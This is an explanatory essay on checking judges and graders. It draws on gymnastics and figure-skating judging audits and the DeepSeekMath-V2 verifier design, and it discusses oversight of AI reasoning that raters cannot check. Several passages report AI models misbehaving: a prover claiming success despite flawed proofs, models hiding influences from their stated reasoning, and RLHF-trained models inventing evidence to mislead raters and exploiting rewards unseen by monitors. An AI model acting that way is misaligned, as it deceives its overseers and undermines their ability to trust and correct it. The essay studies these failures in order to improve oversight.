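When a good result is weak evidence of good reasoning, developers need someone to judge the reasoning itself, and a way to check whether that judge is right. David Hume's eighteenth-century essay *Of the Standard of Taste* approaches a similar problem through a story from *Don Quixote*. Two men taste wine from a cask and call it good, except that one notices a slight taste of leather and the other a taste of iron. People laugh at both until someone empties the cask and finds an old key on a leather thong at the bottom.

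The two tasters reported different faults, leather and iron, and the key showed that both were right. It did not show that the wine was otherwise good. The people who laughed were wrong but agreed with one another, so a vote would have gone against the tasters.

Hume held that the tasters' palates would have been just as fine if nobody had emptied the cask, but others would have been harder to convince. He thought accepted principles of writing could serve as proof in disputes about poetry, as the key did for the wine. To convince a stubborn critic, one shows him a principle at work in examples whose effect he already feels, then shows that it applies to the disputed poem. Unlike the key, which anyone could see, this proof depends on the critic accepting the examples.

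The table lists five ways to check a judge.

| Check | Example outside AI | Counterpart in AI training | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement among judges | Several judges mark one gymnastics routine | Several graders score one run | The judges may share an error |
| Reference panel | Selected experts mark the routine again | Experts regrade a sample of runs | The experts may be no better |
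| Physical measurement | Someone empties the cask | A log lists the files an agent changed | It covers only what can be recorded |
| Later result | Readers still admire a poem centuries later | A repaired program keeps working for months | It comes late and may reflect luck |
| Judge of the judges | An auditor reviews a judge's marks | A second model checks the faults that a grader names | The auditor may also be wrong |

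### Auditing gymnastics judges

The international gymnastics federation (FIG) runs a programme that evaluates its judges. In *Judging the Judges*, Mercier and Heiniger (2018) rebuilt the programme's statistics using more than 118,000 marks for about 18,500 performances at 21 competitions between 2013 and 2016, including the Rio Olympics. Most of the marks were for execution, which judges score out of 10 by deducting points for faults listed in a code.

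The audit first estimates the mark each routine deserved, called the control score. FIG sometimes gets this from a video review, but it did not have reliable reviews for every routine, so Mercier and Heiniger used the median of all the marks available for each routine.

The next step is to find how large an error is normal. Judges differ less over excellent routines than over mediocre ones. In men's artistic gymnastics, the standard deviation of the judges' errors is 0.31 points for a routine at 7.0, 0.15 at 9.0 and 0.09 at 9.5 (Heiniger and Mercier, 2018, *National Bias of International Gymnastics Judges during the 2013–2016 Olympic Cycle*).

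The audit then divides each judge's deviation by the normal error and combines the results:

$$m_{p,j}=\frac{s_{p,j}-c_p}{\sigma_d(c_p)},\qquad M_j=\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{p=1}^{n}m_{p,j}^2}$$

Here s is the mark that judge j gave performance p, c is the control score, and σ is the normal error for apparatus d at that control score. M is the judge's overall score across n performances. A judge who always matches the control score gets 0, and an average judge gets about 1. For example, a mark of 7.2 for a routine with a control score of 7.0 is off by 0.65 normal errors, while a mark of 9.2 for a routine with a control score of 9.0 is off by 1.33. A judge who gave only these two marks would have an overall score of about 1.05.

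Judges' marks vary more on the pommel horse than on the vault. Mercier and Heiniger calculated the normal error separately for each apparatus, so a score of 1 means an average judge on any apparatus. This assumes that marks vary more on the pommel horse because it is harder to judge, not because its judges are worse. FIG considered it highly unlikely that worse judges were the cause.

The audit also flags individual marks that are unusual for the judge who gave them. The threshold is twice the normal error multiplied by the judge's own score M. At a control score of 9.0, a precise judge with an M of 0.5 is flagged for deviating by more than 0.15 points, while an erratic judge with an M of 1.5 can deviate by up to 0.45. A precise judge therefore has less room to cheat unnoticed. The method flags about 5% of marks, and a flag alone does not show dishonesty. FIG reviews video of performances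 on which the judges differed widely.

FIG selects reference judges by hand and gives them extra power. If the two reference judges agree closely with each other but differ enough from the main panel, the final score is the average of the two groups' scores. Mercier and Heiniger found that reference judges were no more accurate than ordinary panel judges, and less accurate in some disciplines, so they recommended removing the extra power. They also found that women judges in artistic gymnastics were about 15% more accurate than men, although the men have more apparatus to judge and receive less training.

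Some disciplines also have artistry judges. Mercier and Heiniger were surprised that these judges' errors varied with the level of the performance in almost the same way as execution judges' errors. This suggests that judges can apply a standard for artistry fairly consistently, but it doesn't show that the standard measures artistry.

### Testing for national bias

Heiniger and Mercier extended the method to test whether judges favour gymnasts from their own country. Their model is

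$$s_{p,j}=c_p+\big(\mu_j+\beta_{\text{same}}I_{\text{same}}+\beta_{\text{rival}}I_{\text{rival}}\big)\,\sigma_d(c_p)+\varepsilon_{p,j}$$

where μ is the judge's general tendency to be generous or strict, and ε is random error. The indicator I_same is 1 if the judge and gymnast share a nationality, and I_rival is 1 if the gymnast ranks immediately above or below a compatriot of the judge. Each indicator is otherwise 0. The coefficients β measure the resulting bias in units of normal error.

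| Discipline | Bias toward compatriots, all gymnasts | Top eight finalists |
|---|---|---|
| Men's artistic | 0.43 | 0.68 |
| Women's artistic | 0.28 | 0.55 |
| Aerobic | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Rhythmic | 0.34 | 0.30 |
| Acrobatic | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| Trampoline | −0.05 | 0.02 |

The acrobatic and trampoline figures are too close to zero to indicate bias, and the estimate for rhythmic finalists is too uncertain. For the best men in artistic gymnastics, the bias is between 0.06 and 0.15 points. Some judges favoured compatriots by two or three times the normal error. Heiniger and Mercier found no significant tendency to mark down a compatriot's closest rivals.

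To see whether judges' bias towards compatriots affected results, researchers recalculated the all-around finals in artistic gymnastics without the marks that judges had given to compatriots. The ranking changed in 42% of these finals, and the medal positions in one. Removing any mark from a small panel can reorder gymnasts with nearly equal scores, so bias may not have caused all of these changes.

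The test compares judges who share the gymnast's nationality with judges who don't, so it can work even if nobody knows exactly what score a routine deserved. It would not detect an error that all the judges shared.

### Why agreement is not accuracy

Suppose each judge's mark is the true level of a performance, plus a bias b that all the judges share, plus an independent error with standard deviation σ. Averaging the marks of n judges shrinks the independent errors but leaves the shared bias unchanged. The panel's mean squared error is

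$$\text{MSE}=\frac{\sigma^2}{n}+b^2$$

The square root of this gives the panel's typical error. The table uses σ = 0.3.

| Judges | Typical error, no shared bias | Typical error, shared bias of 0.2 | Judges' spread in either case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.13 | 0.24 | 0.3 |
| 20 | 0.07 | 0.21 | 0.3 |
| 50 | 0.04 | 0.20 | 0.3 |

When the judges share the bias b, using ten times as many of them reduces the typical error only from 0.24 to 0.20. The spread of their marks doesn't reveal this bias, because subtracting one judge's mark from another's cancels it. A developer who sees several AI graders agree faces the same problem, especially if the graders learned from similar data.

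An audit based on the median can penalise the only accurate judge. Suppose a routine deserves 8.8, four judges give it 9.0 and the fifth gives it 8.8. The median is 9.0, so the four mistaken judges appear perfect and the fifth appears to be off by 1.33 times the normal error. Mercier and Heiniger acknowledge this limitation and recommend careful video reviews to settle such cases. They warn that reviewers may also be biased if they know the judges or have seen the original marks.

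Judges can also agree because they influence one another. Mercier and Heiniger cite an experiment in which gymnastics judges who could see the rest of the panel's marks adjusted their own to match. Paying or promoting judges for agreement would strengthen this tendency.

A bias that all graders share does not change a ranking if it raises every mark equally. It would also have little effect in group relative policy optimization, which subtracts the group's average reward. A shared bias does harm when it favours some runs over others. If every AI grader overrates confident wording, for example, training makes confident wording more common, however many graders the developer adds.

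Finding such a bias requires evidence that doesn't share it. Physical measurement is one source, and Hume's test of time is another. Hume noted that Homer, who had pleased readers in Athens and Rome two thousand years earlier, was still admired in Paris and London. Authority or prejudice may make a bad poet popular for a while, but readers in other times and places are less likely to have the same prejudices, so their agreement is better evidence than agreement among people who share a time and place.

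### Figure skating's reforms

Figure skating has struggled with judges whose errors were not independent. Warner recounts in *Olympics should lead way in AI* that, after the pairs event at the 2002 Winter Olympics in Salt Lake City, a French judge admitted to having been pressured to favour the Russian pair. According to allAfrica's *AI is Coming to Olympic Judging*, the alleged deal offered support in another competition in return. The Russian pair and the Canadian pair they had beaten both eventually received gold medals, and the sport adopted a new scoring system. Heiniger and Mercier cite Eric Zitzewitz's finding that skating judges traded votes and reinforced one another's national bias, while ski jumping judges tended to offset it.

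The scoring system discards the highest and lowest marks for each element, but this did not prevent a dispute at the 2026 Olympics. In ice dance, a French couple beat the American favourites by 225.82 points to 224.39. Livesport.ru's *ИИ вместо судей* (2026) reports that a French judge gave the Americans 129.74 for the free dance, the lowest mark on the panel and more than five points below the average. The judge gave the French couple 137.45, the panel's second-highest mark. A journalist calculated that five of the nine judges had placed the Americans first.

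Discarding extreme marks limits a biased judge's influence but does not remove it. Suppose five judges would honestly give 8.0, 8.1, 8.2, 8.3 and 8.4. Without the highest and lowest, the average is 8.2. If the judge who would have given 8.3 gives 7.0 instead, the 7.0 is discarded, but the 8.0 now counts and the average falls to 8.1. Heiniger and Mercier recommended that gymnastics discard more marks or use the median in all-around finals, but in this example the median also falls by 0.1.

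The International Skating Union (ISU) defended the ice dance judges, saying that a range of marks is normal for any panel. The French judge's marks fit a pattern of national bias, but marks from one event cannot rule out honest disagreement. An audit like the one in gymnastics would look for the same pattern across many of the judge's marks.

The ISU has been testing a more direct check, in which software uses six cameras around the rink to measure jump rotation, height and distance, and the positions held in spins, according to Malay Mail's *Figure skating brings in AI to track jumps, spins amid judging controversies* (2026). The ISU wants to use these measurements first to help officials and perhaps later in scoring. It plans to start with singles, although ice dance has had the most judging disputes.

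The cameras mainly help with the part of the score that already had the clearest rules. A technical panel identifies the number of rotations and certain faults in jumps, and sets difficulty levels for other elements. A separate panel of judges marks how well skaters performed each element and gives component marks for broader qualities of the performance. A Dutch judge told Жуков (2026), in *ISU тестирует внедрение ИИ в судейство в фигурном катании*, that the ISU would test AI in the 2026–27 season only as an assistant to the technical panel, which could accept or reject its suggestions. The ISU's director general said the technology would let judges concentrate on artistry. In David Best's terms, the cameras can establish what a skater did, but judges still decide much of how well the skater did it.

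More precise measurement can also change the standard athletes have to meet. Researchers writing for allAfrica found this concern in artistic gymnastics, where software can detect that an arm or leg is a few degrees out of position even when a human judge would accept the position. If officials apply that precision to a rule written for human eyes, they may enforce a standard that no gymnast can meet.

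The ISU relies more on auditing for the marks that judges still give. It has analysed over 750,000 marks for elements and almost 270,000 component marks from 78 events to find inconsistent judging. In July 2026, it appointed its first head of officials for figure skating, whose role includes evaluating judges and managing their performance. Auditing can identify erratic judges, but a panel can be consistent and still be wrong about artistry.

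The ISU also plans to discuss letting skaters challenge judges' marks, according to Lenta.ru's *ISU рассмотрит возможность разрешить фигуристам оспаривать оценки судей* (2026). Appeals can work well when the dispute is over whether an athlete completed an element. At the 2024 Olympics, officials initially raised the gymnast Jordan Chiles's score by 0.1 after her coach argued that they had not credited an element. Romania then objected that the appeal was four seconds late. An appeal over artistic quality would replace one judgement with another unless the reviewers had better evidence.

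### Training a verifier for proofs

A judge can identify specific faults, such as a false step, more easily in a mathematical proof than in artistry. A proof checker such as Lean can settle whether a proof is valid, but only after someone has translated it into a formal language. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes how DeepSeek trained a model to judge proofs written in ordinary language, then used its verdicts to train a model to write such proofs.

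The researchers collected 17,503 problems from mathematics contests and had an earlier model write proofs. Mathematical experts graded a random sample of the proofs, giving 1 to a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 to one with small errors or missing details, and 0 to one with a fatal flaw. The researchers then trained a verifier to list the faults in each proof and predict the expert's grade. Its reward was highest when its prediction matched that grade.

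Under this reward, the verifier could give a flawed proof the correct grade, invent the faults it listed, and still receive the reward in full. DeepSeek was scoring the verifier by its results, and a correct grade did not show that the verifier's reasons were sound.

The researchers therefore trained a second model, the meta-verifier, to check whether the listed faults exist and justify the grade. Experts supplied training data for this model too, by rating the verifier's analyses. The verifier's reward then became

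$$R_V=(1-|s'-s|)\times m$$

provided that its response followed the required format. Here s is the expert's grade, s′ is the verifier's prediction, and m is the meta-verifier's rating of the analysis. If the verifier predicts the right grade but the meta-verifier rates its reasons at 0, it earns nothing.

With this reward, the average quality score of the analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the predicted grades stayed as accurate as before. But the scores came from the meta-verifier, and the verifier had been trained to score well with it, so ratings from independent experts would have been stronger evidence.

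The meta-verifier has an easier task than the verifier because it only has to check a fault that the verifier has already named, not find one. A second judge that checks the first can therefore help even if it is no better at the original task. Reference judges in gymnastics lack this advantage because they mark the same routine under the same conditions as the other judges.

### Rewarding proofs and candour

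The model that writes the proofs, called the prover, also has to grade its own work. DeepSeek found that without special training it tended to claim success even when the verifier could easily find flaws. Its reward combines the quality of the proof with the quality of its self-assessment:

$$R=0.76\,s+0.24\,(1-|s'-s|)\,m$$

Here s is the verifier's grade for the proof, s′ is the grade the prover gives itself, and m is the rating of the prover's analysis of its own work. The verifier's grade replaces the expert's. The table shows the reward when m is 1.

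| Verifier's grade for the proof | Prover grades itself accurately | Prover claims a perfect proof |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0.24 | 0 |

If the verifier notices a flaw, admitting it always earns more than denying it, and repairing it earns more still. But if the verifier misses the flaw and gives the proof a 1, a false claim of success earns the full reward, and an honest admission earns less.

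As the prover improved, its mistakes became harder to find, so the verifier needed new training data. DeepSeek had the verifier analyse each new proof many times. Whenever an analysis reported a fault, the meta-verifier assessed that report several times, and a majority of those assessments had to confirm it. If enough confirmed analyses gave the proof the lowest grade it had received, that grade became its label. If no analysis found a genuine fault, the label was 1. The researchers discarded unclear cases or sent them to experts.

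This procedure avoids one weakness of taking the median by letting a minority of analyses lower a grade if their objections hold up. It also makes repeated checking worthwhile. If each analysis has a 20% chance of finding a certain fault, the chance that 64 independent analyses all miss it is less than one in a million. But if the verifier never recognises that kind of fault, 64 analyses are no better than one, just as adding judges does not remove a shared bias.

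### Results and the remaining human grades

For the hardest problems, the prover started with 64 proofs, and the software produced 64 analyses of each. The prover used these analyses to revise the most promising proofs until one passed all 64 checks, for up to 16 rounds. Mathematical experts then graded the best proof for each problem.

| Contest | Result by expert grading | Share of points |
|---|---|---|
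| International Mathematical Olympiad 2025 | 5 of 6 problems solved | 83.3% |
| China Mathematical Olympiad 2024 | 4 of 6 solved, partial credit on another | 73.8% |
| Putnam 2024, a competition for undergraduates | 11 of 12 solved, small errors in the other | 98.3% |

The two olympiad results would have earned gold medals. On the Putnam, the system scored 118 of 120 points, compared with 90 for the best human competitor. Shao and colleagues report that the proofs for the fully solved problems passed all 64 checks, and that on the other problems the prover usually identified the real faults in its work. These results are good evidence that the verifier's judgements matched expert opinion on these problems.

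Shao and colleagues also report that the system beat GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 91 problems of their own. That comparison is less convincing because their verifier graded all the proofs, and they had trained the prover to score well with that verifier. The results from repeated self-correction on another set of olympiad problems have the same weakness.

In the last two rounds of training, automatic labels replaced all new human grading. DeepSeek says checks showed that these labels agreed well with expert judgement, but it gives no figures. The process still depended on earlier expert grades, which had trained the verifier to recognise complete proofs and the meta-verifier to recognise justified criticisms. The researchers also wrote the grading rules, and experts assessed the final contest proofs.

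If those experts had all missed the same kind of gap, the verifier could have learned to miss it too, and the prover could have received full reward for proofs that contained it. More automatic checking by the same models would be unlikely to reveal the problem. Translating some of the accepted proofs into Lean could reveal it, because Lean would not accept the formal proof until someone filled the gap.

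## Where human verdicts on manner can no longer be checked

The proof checker Lean can expose a gap in a proof that every expert overlooked, but overseers have no comparable test for many judgements of manner. A verdict is uncheckable when the rater's overseers have no independent test that could show it wrong. Training on such a verdict still reinforces whatever the rater approved, even though the overseers can't find out whether the rater was right.

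### Costly checks and missing ones

Experts can still check an AI system's work when doing so takes them a week. In February 2026, OpenAI ran an internal model on First Proof, a challenge of ten research-level problems set by leading mathematicians. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) cautioned that correctness on such problems is hard to establish without expert review. Scientific American reported that experts would need days to vet the submissions to the challenge, and that they were already questioning some that had looked credible at first. Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim* reported that, after expert feedback, OpenAI concluded that at least five of its attempts were probably correct and that one it had been confident about was wrong.

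When checks are expensive, a developer can check a small sample. If experts re-mark 200 randomly chosen approvals from a training run and find 20 mistakes, about 10% of the other approvals are probably mistaken too. When no independent test exists, re-marking produces only a second opinion, which may contain the same mistakes.

Whether a verdict can be checked also depends on who has the evidence. In October 2026, OpenAI announced that a model had proved that Yang–Mills theory, a framework used in particle physics, has a sound mathematical basis. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that the company has kept the 1,147-page proof private while a committee of five physicists decides what to do with it. The committee can check the proof with great effort, but other mathematicians cannot until someone lets them read it.

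Five conditions make verdicts harder to check:

- The reasoning exceeds the rater's competence.
- The written reasoning is not what produced the answer.
- No result arrives that could correct the verdict.
- Training has rewarded the system for the rater's approval.
- The AI graders who help the rater make the same errors.

When only one of these holds, overseers can usually find another test. They run out of tests when several hold at once.

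### Reasoning beyond the rater's competence

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts from an unreleased model. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* describes them as 372 families of related results from an evaluation of about 4,000 problems. Most followed one fixed procedure and took the equivalent of about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro.

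Some experts could not follow the manuscripts in their own fields. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) reports that a senior mathematician found the one on a favourite problem so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have put it straight in the bin. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at 30 manuscripts related to his specialism. He thought seven were of note, and only one had a Lean proof.

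Within a day, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error, which invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on. It revised 14 others. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* credits an internal audit with finding the error, while Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) credits outside experts. Either way, a person or a program could recognise the mistake, so the original verdict on those manuscripts could be checked.

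About 42% of the main results have a Lean proof, according to Infobae. If each of the 372 families has one main result, about 216 lack one. OpenAI concedes that some of these may contain errors. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the manuscripts to be correct or repairable but thinks some proofs will contain errors, possibly serious. In August, by contrast, OpenAI had announced only ten results, and Zvi, in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, quotes the company as saying that its model had formalised all of them.

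Difficult mathematics and bad writing can both stop a reader from following a proof, but developers can do more about the writing. OpenAI had a person edit one of the 722 proofs, on the Riemann zeta function, to make it easier to read. The evidence so far shows that many of these proofs take a lot of work to check, but not that any of them is permanently beyond human mathematicians. Someone rating an AI system's runs during training is in a worse position, because they usually have minutes for each run and may know less than a specialist.

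### Written reasoning that did not produce the answer

A rater may correctly judge an argument to be sound even though the model reached its answer in some other way. The rater then learns little about the reasoning that training is supposed to improve. CeSIA's *Process Oversight*, a chapter of an AI safety textbook, lists three requirements for relying on written reasoning: it must actually lead to the conclusion, include every necessary step, and contain no hidden messages.

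Researchers can test the first requirement by changing the reasoning. In experiments from 2023 that CeSIA describes, they cut the chain of thought short or inserted a mistake, then checked whether the model's answer changed. If it stayed the same, the model had probably not needed the reasoning. Models depended on their reasoning more for some tasks than for others, and more capable models often depended on it less. The models tested are now old, and their successors write much longer chains of thought.

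Other researchers plant an influence and check whether the model mentions it. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic put hints into multiple-choice questions. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time. In Yan and Hewitt's 2026 experiments, their monitor missed most of the runs in which a model exploited a faulty reward.

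These researchers could measure omissions because they knew what they had planted and could run the same prompt without it. An overseer who suspects a particular influence can make the same comparison. In ordinary training, though, a prompt contains many possible influences, and the overseer may not suspect the one that mattered.

Even complete and candid reasoning does not reveal what a model failed to consider. CeSIA compares this to how people drive species to extinction, usually by clearing forests or polluting rivers without thinking about the species. If an AI system's plan has a harmful side effect it never considered, the rater has no faulty step to mark down. The rater would have to predict the harm independently, so catching it again depends on the rater's competence.

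### No result to correct the verdict

Experts thought AlphaGo's move 37 was a mistake, but the game's result a few hours later gave them a reason to reconsider. Research seldom gets such a quick result. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents on the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One paper was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about how to detect when a model meets data unlike what it is used to.

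Agents running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, and separate credits for experiments. They did all the engineering themselves, except for one software bug that the researchers had to fix. Researchers who had written the original papers then graded the agents' papers as conference reviewers would, and rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. One reviewer objected that an agent had tried a few unsuccessful signals and concluded that no such signal could work. Another found the choice of experiments bizarre and the writing so hedged that it hid what the agent had done. A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol failed in similar ways.

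These authors were unusually well qualified because they had spent months on the same questions. But they knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach. Ordinary peer review would not reliably check them. Kirgis and colleagues cite experiments in which NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if the process had been run again.

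Parts of the authors' verdicts can still be checked. Someone could test more signals to find out whether the agent gave up too soon, and other experts can judge the material that the researchers released for themselves. A paper's significance is harder to check because it depends partly on what later researchers make of it, which may take years. In these two cases, the agents' papers were weak enough that the authors had little doubt. A paper that the authors could not fully understand would be harder to judge, since rejecting it might show only the limits of their understanding.

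Sometimes the later result is itself a judgement. The obvious result of the letter to a bereaved person is how the recipient feels about it, but their answer may depend on when they are asked. *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings*, a dialogue about training AI on human feedback, gives the example of a theme park visitor who spends 95% of the day in queues, though queues make up only about 30% of the memory. A rating given in the queue would differ from one given afterwards, and neither is a definitive measure of how good the day was.

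### Training on approval

Raters can be fairly accurate on the arguments a model writes at first and much less accurate on those it writes after training. Let s be the share of arguments that are sound, a the share of sound arguments that raters pass, and b the share of unsound ones that they pass. Then

$$\text{approval}=sa+(1-s)b,\qquad \text{sound share of approved}=\frac{sa}{sa+(1-s)b}$$

Suppose a model writes equal numbers of sound and unsound arguments, and raters approve 90% of the sound ones and 30% of the unsound ones. Overall, they approve 60%, and 75% of the approved arguments are sound. If training makes the unsound arguments so persuasive that raters approve 80% of them, overall approval rises to 85%, but only 53% of the approved arguments are sound.

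The last column of the table shows a different model, whose reasoning has improved while the raters have stayed as accurate as before.

| | Before training | Unsound arguments more persuasive | More arguments sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound share of all arguments | 50% | 50% | 92% |
| Unsound arguments that raters pass | 30% | 80% | 30% |
| Approval | 60% | 85% | 85% |
| Sound share of approved arguments | 75% | 53% | 97% |

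A developer who sees only the approval rate cannot tell the last two columns apart. If experts could check 100 approved arguments, they would find about 47 unsound ones in the first case and about three in the second. Without an independent test, the developer may mistake the first case for an improvement. Training also weakens when raters become easier to persuade, because a sound argument is then only ten percentage points more likely to win approval than an unsound one, down from 60.

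Selection can produce this change without any intention to deceive. As *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings* points out, training discourages the misrepresentations that raters catch and reinforces the ones they miss. If developers collected all the ratings in advance, the model being trained could not adapt to the raters, but it could learn to exploit the reward model trained on those ratings.

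One participant in the dialogue asks why a reward that is slightly wrong in a predictable direction should be disastrous. The other replies that small errors are tolerable if they stay small everywhere, but that human ratings are far off in some situations and training pushes a system towards them. Whether such a reward is disastrous therefore depends on how large the raters' worst errors are, which their average accuracy does not show.

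Style is one known source of error. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier studies which found that people approve flawed answers that are assertive, flattering or long. Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote for the better of two AI answers, provides evidence from many more votes. In 2024, its operators added length and formatting to the statistical model behind their rankings, and length had the largest effect of the style features they measured. This effect may not all be error, since longer answers may contain more useful information, but a voter in a hurry may reward length even when the extra text adds nothing.

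### An experiment with human raters

Wen and colleagues tested whether ordinary training on human feedback makes raters less accurate. They trained two models from 2023, each with about seven billion parameters. One chose between two answers to questions about passages of around 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice, and the other wrote programs.

For the questions, the researchers tried two reward models, one trained on people's ratings of arguments about similar questions and the other on votes from Chatbot Arena. They had too few human ratings to train a reward model for programming, so they rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests. In a pilot study, people had mostly relied on simple tests of their own.

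The researchers then hired 35 people to judge the answers and ten students to judge the programs. Raters had three minutes per answer or ten minutes per program, did not know whether the output came from before or after training, and earned more for correct judgements. The researchers could compare their verdicts with answer keys and full sets of tests.

| Task and source of reward | Rise in approval, percentage points | Wrong outputs approved | Raters' overall error |
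|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, ratings of similar arguments | 6.0 | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 14.3 | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

The models barely became more accurate, if at all. In the first experiment, raters choosing between two answers ended up doing worse than chance. They still used the full three minutes, and those judging programs spent slightly longer on the later ones, so the raters had not become lazier. When the researchers rewarded correct answers instead, the resulting models misled raters far less often.

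After training, the question-answering model invented more convincing evidence and argued for wrong answers more consistently. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read, so raters relied more on their own tests, which its faulty programs often passed. The researchers also tried a detector that uses a model's internal activations. It had worked almost perfectly on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed programs, but it did little better than chance here.

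The study's estimate of the effect's size is now mainly of historical interest, because the models were small and the raters had little time. The programming model had also learned from simple tests rather than from people's approval. A similar pattern has since appeared with AI graders. In rubric experiments by Mahmoud and colleagues, scores rose while factual correctness fell.

Every verdict in Wen and colleagues' study could be checked, because people with more time had already worked out the right answers. An experiment can measure how often raters are wrong only on tasks where someone can find the right answer, so conclusions about uncheckable verdicts have to be inferred from checkable ones.

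### AI graders that share the errors

An AI grader helps most when it notices errors that the human rater misses. If it makes the same errors, its approval adds little, as with a gymnastics panel whose judges share a bias.

There is reason to expect AI graders to share some of human raters' errors. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Elliot Kim and colleagues found that on one leaderboard, two models that both got a question wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. More accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies. The study did not compare models with human raters, but developers often train graders on human preferences, so a grader may learn the raters' weakness for confident or lengthy answers as well as their good judgement.

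### What the remedies address

All four main remedies help when the reasoning exceeds the rater's competence, but they differ in which other conditions they leave in place.

| Remedy | What it offers | What can defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| AI critics | They point out faults that the rater missed | They share the rater's errors or judge the faults' importance badly |
| Debate | An opponent exposes misleading claims | The judge cannot verify either side's evidence |
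| Splitting the judgement | The rater faces questions small enough to answer | The parts look sound but the whole is not |
| Formal proof | A program checks the argument, whoever approves of it | The formal proof differs from the written argument |

The agents in the study by Kirgis and colleagues could get AI criticism of their drafts from another agent, which saw only the paper and a review form, and from three outside reviewing tools. In 15 rounds of revision, the reviewing agent never recommended acceptance. It raised many of the same faults as the human authors did, including hand-picked examples, but listed the serious ones among many minor ones. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats, and they gave too much weight to the most lenient outside tool.

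This shows that AI critics can name real faults, but not that they can tell good research from bad. Both papers deserved rejection, so a critic that rejected everything would have done just as well. Running the critics on the original authors' papers too would have been a better test. Critics are most useful when they identify a fault that someone can confirm, such as a sign error on a particular line, and less useful when they give an overall verdict. The mathematician writing in Information Age asked GPT-5.6 Sol about one of OpenAI's high-profile results, and the reply called the result "a serious hallucination". A reader who cannot follow the proof cannot tell which model to believe.

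Debate gives the judge two opposing models instead of one critic. Akbir Khan and colleagues tested it in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), using the same collection of passages and questions as Wen and colleagues. Two models argued for different answers about a passage that the judge could not read. Human judges chose correctly 88% of the time, compared with 60% without a debate. More persuasive debaters made the judges more accurate, whereas a more persuasive model made raters less accurate in Wen and colleagues' experiment. Having an opponent may explain much of the difference, but the debaters could also quote the passage, and software confirmed which quotations were genuine. A debate about whether a research question matters has no passage to quote. Debate offers some protection against systems trained to win approval, but the best evidence for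 it comes from disputes in which the judge could verify some of the facts.

The withdrawn manuscripts illustrate a weakness of splitting a judgement into parts. Two of them relied on a construction from related work, and that construction contained the error. A rater who took the construction as given and checked only the steps in the two manuscripts could have approved every step. Someone also has to decide how much each fault matters, and the AI critics did this poorly. Byrnes's auditor faces the same problem with the aircraft designer's question about bolts, because the question's value depends on the rest of the project.

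Formal proof is the strongest check. The proof checker Lean gives a result at once, is unaffected by persuasive style, and does not share the blind spots of human raters or AI graders. In September 2026, OpenAI used Lean for a claimed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion. According to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*, the model took about 88 hours to find the solution and another 17 to formalise and verify it.

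But a Lean proof may differ from the argument that a reader sees. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) gave ChatGPT an incorrect proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof factored the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², although the correct factors are (x − 1)²(x + 1). When asked to write the argument in Lean, ChatGPT used the correct factors. Lean accepted the result, but the original argument was still wrong.

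Bastounis and colleagues found similar differences in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes work. One lemma in the paper bounds the first m derivatives of a function using m + 4 derivatives of another. The closest statement in the Lean code needs m + 5, which makes it weaker, and its proof uses a different calculation. They accept that the Lean code establishes the theorem and do not say that the written proof is wrong, but they argue that the paper needs the same scrutiny as any other. According to Hindustan Times, OpenAI responded that its models may have found two distinct proofs.

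Bastounis and colleagues also argue that no program can guarantee a faithful translation of every mathematical text, because resolving the ambiguities of ordinary language is harder than the halting problem, which no program can solve. Someone therefore has to compare a particular passage with its translation, as Bastounis and colleagues did. Lean has verified an outcome, namely that the theorem has a valid proof. A rater who approves the reasoning in the paper is still judging manner, and the Lean proof can correct that judgement only where the two arguments match.
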